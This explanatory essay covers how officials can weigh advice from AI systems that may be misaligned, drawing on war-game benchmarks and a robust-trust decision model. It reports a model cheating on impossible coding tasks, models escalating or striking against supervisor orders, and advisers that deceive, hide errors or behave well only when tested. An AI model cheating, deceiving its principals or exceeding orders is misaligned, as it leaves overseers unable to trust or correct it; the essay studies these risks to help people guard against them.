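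*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. When people were unsure of the answer, AI systems were as persuasive when they argued for a falsehood as when they argued for the truth. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when AI systems made the arguments than when people did.

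An official reading a safety assessment will usually be one of the unsure people, so she should give little weight to how convincing the debaters are and more to claims that she or somebody she trusts can check. Some organisations could make this a rule by letting the judge count only points that an assistant has verified. This would exclude some good arguments, but it would take away a persuasive liar's main advantage. Like peer prediction, it would still fail if neither system was willing to reveal the truth.

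### What outsiders can test in a system card

Developers publish some of their safety judgements in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model tried to cheat 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. Anyone with access to the model could check this figure without trusting Anthropic, by writing 100 such tasks and counting how often the model tried to cheat. The result would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points for tasks of that kind.

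Such a test can show outsiders that the model is capable of cheating, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that never cheats may have recognised the test. Even an outsider who confirmed the 45% exactly would still have to judge what it implies. Cheating on an impossible task might be a habit the model picked up in training, with no bearing on whether it would deceive people about anything important.

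The public cannot check some of the evidence in system cards. The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a company could form its overall assessment partly through surveys like this. Outsiders cannot repeat such a survey without access to the staff. The staff may also have seen the same demonstrations and heard one another's opinions, so 20 answers could provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

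That access may be improving. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). In November, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Evaluators inside a company can question its staff, rerun its experiments and look for results that it left out of the system card. They can establish what the company did and measured, but they have no more direct way than the company does to find out whether the next model is scheming.

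They could, however, test the process that produces the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team tells an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. Because the agent is told to deceive, the exercise covers misaligned advisers as well as mistaken ones. If the reviewers found 12 of 20 hidden errors, the company would know that its review misses roughly 40% of errors like these, though an agent with its own reasons to deceive might hide its errors better.

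## Strategic advice from AI in simulated crises, and how far to follow it

When President Kennedy read that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance of success", he thought the odds were good. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy afterwards resented his advisers' vagueness, and that Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on putting the odds at about 30%.

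A number would have cleared up the misunderstanding, but Kennedy would still have had to decide whether 30% was good enough. Suppose that he valued success at +100 and failure at −50. On average, the invasion was then worth

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5

so he should have cancelled it. If he had valued failure at −40, the result would have been +2 and he should have gone ahead. A recommendation combines a probability with a judgement about what the outcomes are worth, and an adviser who just says "go ahead" reveals neither.

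Officials can avoid the vague wording by asking an AI adviser for numbers. Researchers have put language models into simulated crises to learn what such advisers tend to recommend.

### Which countries the models tell to fight

In an early test published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, which sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

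Later researchers replaced the invented nations with real ones. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and substituted different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a state declares a border treaty void because it considers the treaty unequal, and the disputed area holds key resources. The model must advise the state either to accept the border or to occupy the disputed area with troops.

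When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern was similar when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a similar leaning in all eight models of an expanded test, in which the models also advised France to escalate.

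The list of options mattered too. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more warlike models when it had two options, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a third, it usually chose the threat. An official who drafts the options for an AI adviser therefore partly determines its advice.

### The same question five times

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, point out that AI models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. Their 151 scenarios cover crises, arms-control agreements, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build a bomb. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.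 Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers but made threats in 8% to 22% of them. The models' answers also varied when the question stayed the same.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear threat or use in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
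| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An official who asks a model only once could easily miss how much its advice varies. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of not showing it. With five runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Repeating the question takes little effort, and mixed answers would show her that the model's advice is inconsistent.

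A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate (58%), but it also had the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%). Caution in one area also did not always carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never chose to use nuclear weapons, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

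The country asking for advice made a large difference. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The 2025 benchmark found almost the opposite, as models recommended more force to the United States than to its rivals, but it tested older models and its escalation questions had no nuclear options. Some of the variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The percentages alone don't show whether the variation comes from prejudice about a country or knowledge of its policy.

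Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It had no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a test in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

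Multiple-choice questions leave out some of what a good adviser would say. When the researchers repeated a few arms-control questions with "None of the above" added, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### Games with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play whole crises against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time.

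At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and beat its rivals in six of eight. Its opponents misjudged it because of its past restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's frequent failure to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which one of the game's random accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war.

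When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once it reached the nuclear level, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. An opponent who had judged Claude only by its low-stakes announcements would have trusted it at the wrong moment. A model's record on small matters may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act on large ones, though bluffing a rival in a war game does not show that a model would mislead the official it works for.

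The rules probably explain part of the violence. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a player with enough territory won, so a model that always held back would tend to lose. The instructions also told one of the two players that it was a risk-taking leader fond of dramatic gestures. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the other differences between scenarios. The models were playing leaders, and they might be more careful when advising one.

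### What an official can learn from a simulation

Researchers can use simulations to measure whether a model gives the same advice when asked again, which options it tends to recommend, and whether a country's name, a deadline or an extra option changes its answer. They cannot tell from this whether the advice is right. Both benchmark papers state that they have no correct answers to compare it with.

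Some researchers compare the models with people instead. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefing and options as groups of students. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compared how eight models behaved in a simulated crisis over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. In an earlier war game simulating a US-China conflict, models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Such a difference is worth investigating, but agreement with people would not prove that the advice is sound, because human advisers can also be wrong, as some of Kennedy's were.

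Restraint is not always right either. In Payne's games, opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they predicted it would hold back. A model that always recommended restraint would look safe on both benchmarks but would give a government bad advice in a crisis where restraint invited an attack.

If a model recommends nuclear threats at random in simulated crises, an official has a strong reason not to consult it in a real one. Good results are weaker evidence, because a misaligned system might recognise the simulation and behave well only until a real crisis. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that advice in a crisis can appear confident and still be dangerously biased.

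### A limit on trust

In *Robust Trust*, the economists Dworczak and Smolin (2026) solve one version of this problem. Their adviser truthfully reports what it believes with a known probability *a*. Otherwise it can say anything, and the person it advises prepares for whatever would hurt her most. She does this because she cannot rule out anything a misaligned AI system might say, and the model does not assume that the system wants the worst for her.

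They prove that her best rule is to accept reports within a certain range, the trust region, at face value and to treat any report outside it as if it were at the nearest limit. If her limits are 20% and 80%, she would accept a report that an attack is 60% likely, but treat a report of 99% as 80%. A liar does the most damage with extreme reports, because those change her behaviour most. It has little use for moderate reports, so she can take them as honest.

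The simplest case has an adviser who knows for certain whether an attack is coming, when the official herself thinks the chances are even. She has to state a probability, and her loss is the squared gap between it and the outcome, as in the Brier score. An honest adviser reports 100% or 0%, and a lying one reports the opposite. If she treats a report of 100% as *t*, and a report of 0% as 1 − *t*, her expected loss is

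a(1 − t)² + (1 − a)t²

This is smallest when *t* equals *a*. If the adviser is truthful with probability 0.8, she should therefore treat certainty as 80%, and her loss will be

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

With no advice, she would say 50% and lose 0.25. If she believed every report completely, she would lose 0.20 on average. The adviser would be honest 80% of the time, and she would then lose nothing, but the other 20% of the time it would make her completely wrong, and she would lose 1.

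These figures meet Dworczak and Smolin's test for an optimal rule. A rule is optimal if it is her best reply to some strategy of the misaligned adviser and that strategy also hurts her most under the rule. Here the most harmful strategy is always to lie. If the adviser is honest 80% of the time and lies the rest of the time, Bayes' rule gives a probability of exactly 80%.

The limits are tighter when an honest adviser is seldom certain. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults an AI system that has read an X-ray, and its honest reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The formula from that example also applies to the official's squared loss if her adviser's honest reports are spread the same way. The table shows the highest probability she should accept.

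| Chance that the adviser is truthful | Adviser who always knows the answer | Adviser whose honest reports are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

She should treat a claim of certainty from the second adviser as a 92% probability, even if that adviser is truthful 99% of the time. An honest adviser of this kind is hardly ever certain, while a liar wants to seem certain, so the claim is suspicious.

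The method can also allow for honest mistakes. Suppose that an honest adviser's information is right nine times out of ten, so it reports 90% or 10% instead of 100% or 0%. A lying adviser has the same information and reports the reverse, so it is accidentally right one time in ten. If the adviser is truthful with probability 0.8, its reports point the right way in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases

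so she should treat a report of 90% as 74%.

### When she can only say yes or no

An official estimating a probability can move her estimate part of the way towards the adviser's. When she must choose an action, she often can't compromise in this way, because a government either launches an invasion or does not. Dworczak and Smolin show that when there are only two actions and the official has no private information, she should almost always either follow the adviser completely or ignore it.

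Suppose a decision-maker must say whether a truce will hold, and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She thinks there is a 90% chance it will hold, so if she ignores her AI adviser and says yes, she expects to score 0.9 on average. If she follows an adviser that knows the answer, she can be sure of averaging only *a*, the probability that the adviser is truthful, because a misaligned adviser would always give her the wrong answer. Advice therefore helps only if *a* is above 0.9. Following an adviser that is truthful 85% of the time is worse than ignoring it, even though it knows far more than she does.

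The paper's general formula gives the same threshold. Let G be what she would gain by switching from her first choice to the alternative in the cases where the alternative is better, averaged over all cases. Let L be what she would lose by switching in the cases where her first choice is better, averaged in the same way. She should follow the adviser only if *a* is above

max(L, G) ÷ (L + G)

In the truce example, L is 0.9 and G is 0.1, which gives 0.9.

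The threshold depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack, and the official can mobilise the army or leave it in barracks. A needless mobilisation does 1 unit of harm, while failing to mobilise before an attack does 9. L is then 0.9 × 1 and G is 0.1 × 9, so both are 0.9 and the threshold is only 0.5. When the choice is close, she can use a much less trustworthy adviser, because a lie would do little more harm than the truth would do good. When one option is clearly better before she hears any advice, she should listen only to an adviser she trusts almost completely.

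Advice from a doubtful source can be more useful when there are many possible answers. Suppose that four states are equally likely to have ordered a cyberattack and the adviser knows which one did. Its answer can be useful whenever *a*, the chance that it tells the truth, is above 25%, because its lies are split among three wrong names and cannot fully cancel out its truthful answers. This holds only if the decision-maker can act on small differences in probability, for example by dividing investigators among the suspects, and not if she can only retaliate against one state or do nothing.

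### Nobody knows how trustworthy the adviser is

Dworczak and Smolin take *a* as given, but an official has no direct way to measure it. In the example with even odds, suppose that she assumes *a* is 0.8 and treats certainty as 80%, but the true figure is 0.6. Her guaranteed loss is then

0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28

This is more than the 0.25 she would lose without advice. In this example she breaks even if the true figure is 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and the figure she assumed.

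If she can only say that *a* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, her safest choice is 0.6. Treating the adviser's certainty as a 60% probability limits her loss to 0.24, which is barely better than having no advice. If the adviser was in fact truthful 90% of the time, she would lose 0.18 when she could have lost 0.09. If she cannot say that it is truthful more than half the time, she should ignore its advice.

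A track record isn't enough to establish the *a* in the formula, which is the chance that the adviser is truthful about this question, because a misaligned adviser can answer every earlier question honestly. Honest systems can also behave differently when circumstances change. An estimate of GPT-5.2's restraint based on Payne's open-ended games would have been badly wrong for the games with deadlines.

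Knowing which way an adviser would mislead her is useful even if she doesn't know how often it would. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and a misaligned adviser would always report an attack. She can then believe any report of no attack. She hears a report of an attack in every case where one is coming and in 20% of cases where none is, so after such a report she should put the probability of an attack at 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. Her expected loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.08. If she is wrong about the direction and the adviser does its worst, her expected loss is about 0.18, which is still less than 0.25.

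Simulated crises can help a decision-maker judge how far to follow a model's advice, because they measure which way the model leans. The leanings found so far depend on the country, the options and the deadline, so she would need to test the model on questions close to her own. Such a test will probably reveal an accidental lean towards escalation, but it may not reveal an aim that the model is hiding.

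### Second opinions and reversible steps

Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation send extreme recommendations for more tests, a second reading or explicit human approval. In their medical example, the doctor never orders more tests on the AI system's report unless her own information supports it. This safeguard works because she has examined the patient herself. An official who has read only the AI adviser's memo has no separate evidence, and AI systems can be more persuasive than expert humans. Dworczak and Smolin cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from an AI system made even experienced radiologists less accurate.

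She can also look for a step that she could later take back. Suppose that an adviser urges her to strike first because an attack is coming. She estimates the cost of each course of action:

| Course of action | If an attack is coming | If no attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Put forces on alert and keep watching | 30 | 2 |
| Strike first | 20 | 100 |

With these invented figures, doing nothing is best if the chance of an attack is below about 3%, striking first is best if it is above about 91%, and the alert is best in between. If she starts from even odds and the adviser is truthful with probability 0.8, its reports can move her estimate no lower than 20% and no higher than 80%. The alert is best throughout that range, so the adviser cannot persuade her to strike or to abandon the alert. This protects her from false reports, but it also means that an honest adviser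 cannot persuade her to strike, even when it is right.

Unlike limiting her trust alone, the alert gives her time to collect evidence that doesn't come from the adviser. She also needs to know *a* less precisely, because in this example she would make the same choice for any value from 0.5 to about 0.9. She still has to estimate the downsides of each option, and she should not leave that to the adviser, which could make the alert look useless by exaggerating its downsides.

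Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. The other side may see an alert as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, as Payne's models often did. At a 5% chance of attack, the expected loss is 5 if she does nothing and 3.4 if she orders an alert. But if the alert itself raised the chance to 15%, the expected loss from ordering it would be 6.2, and she would do better to leave her forces where they are.

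Waiting can also be irreversible, because the chance to stop an attack may pass. A misaligned AI adviser could exploit this by telling a decision-maker that she has only until midnight, so someone else should confirm any deadline before she acts on it. The adviser could also recommend a series of small steps, such as an alert, then a blockade, then a warning shot, each of which seems easy to reverse. To guard against this, she can decide before a crisis how far she will go on the adviser's word alone, and judge each new step by how far it would take her from where she started.
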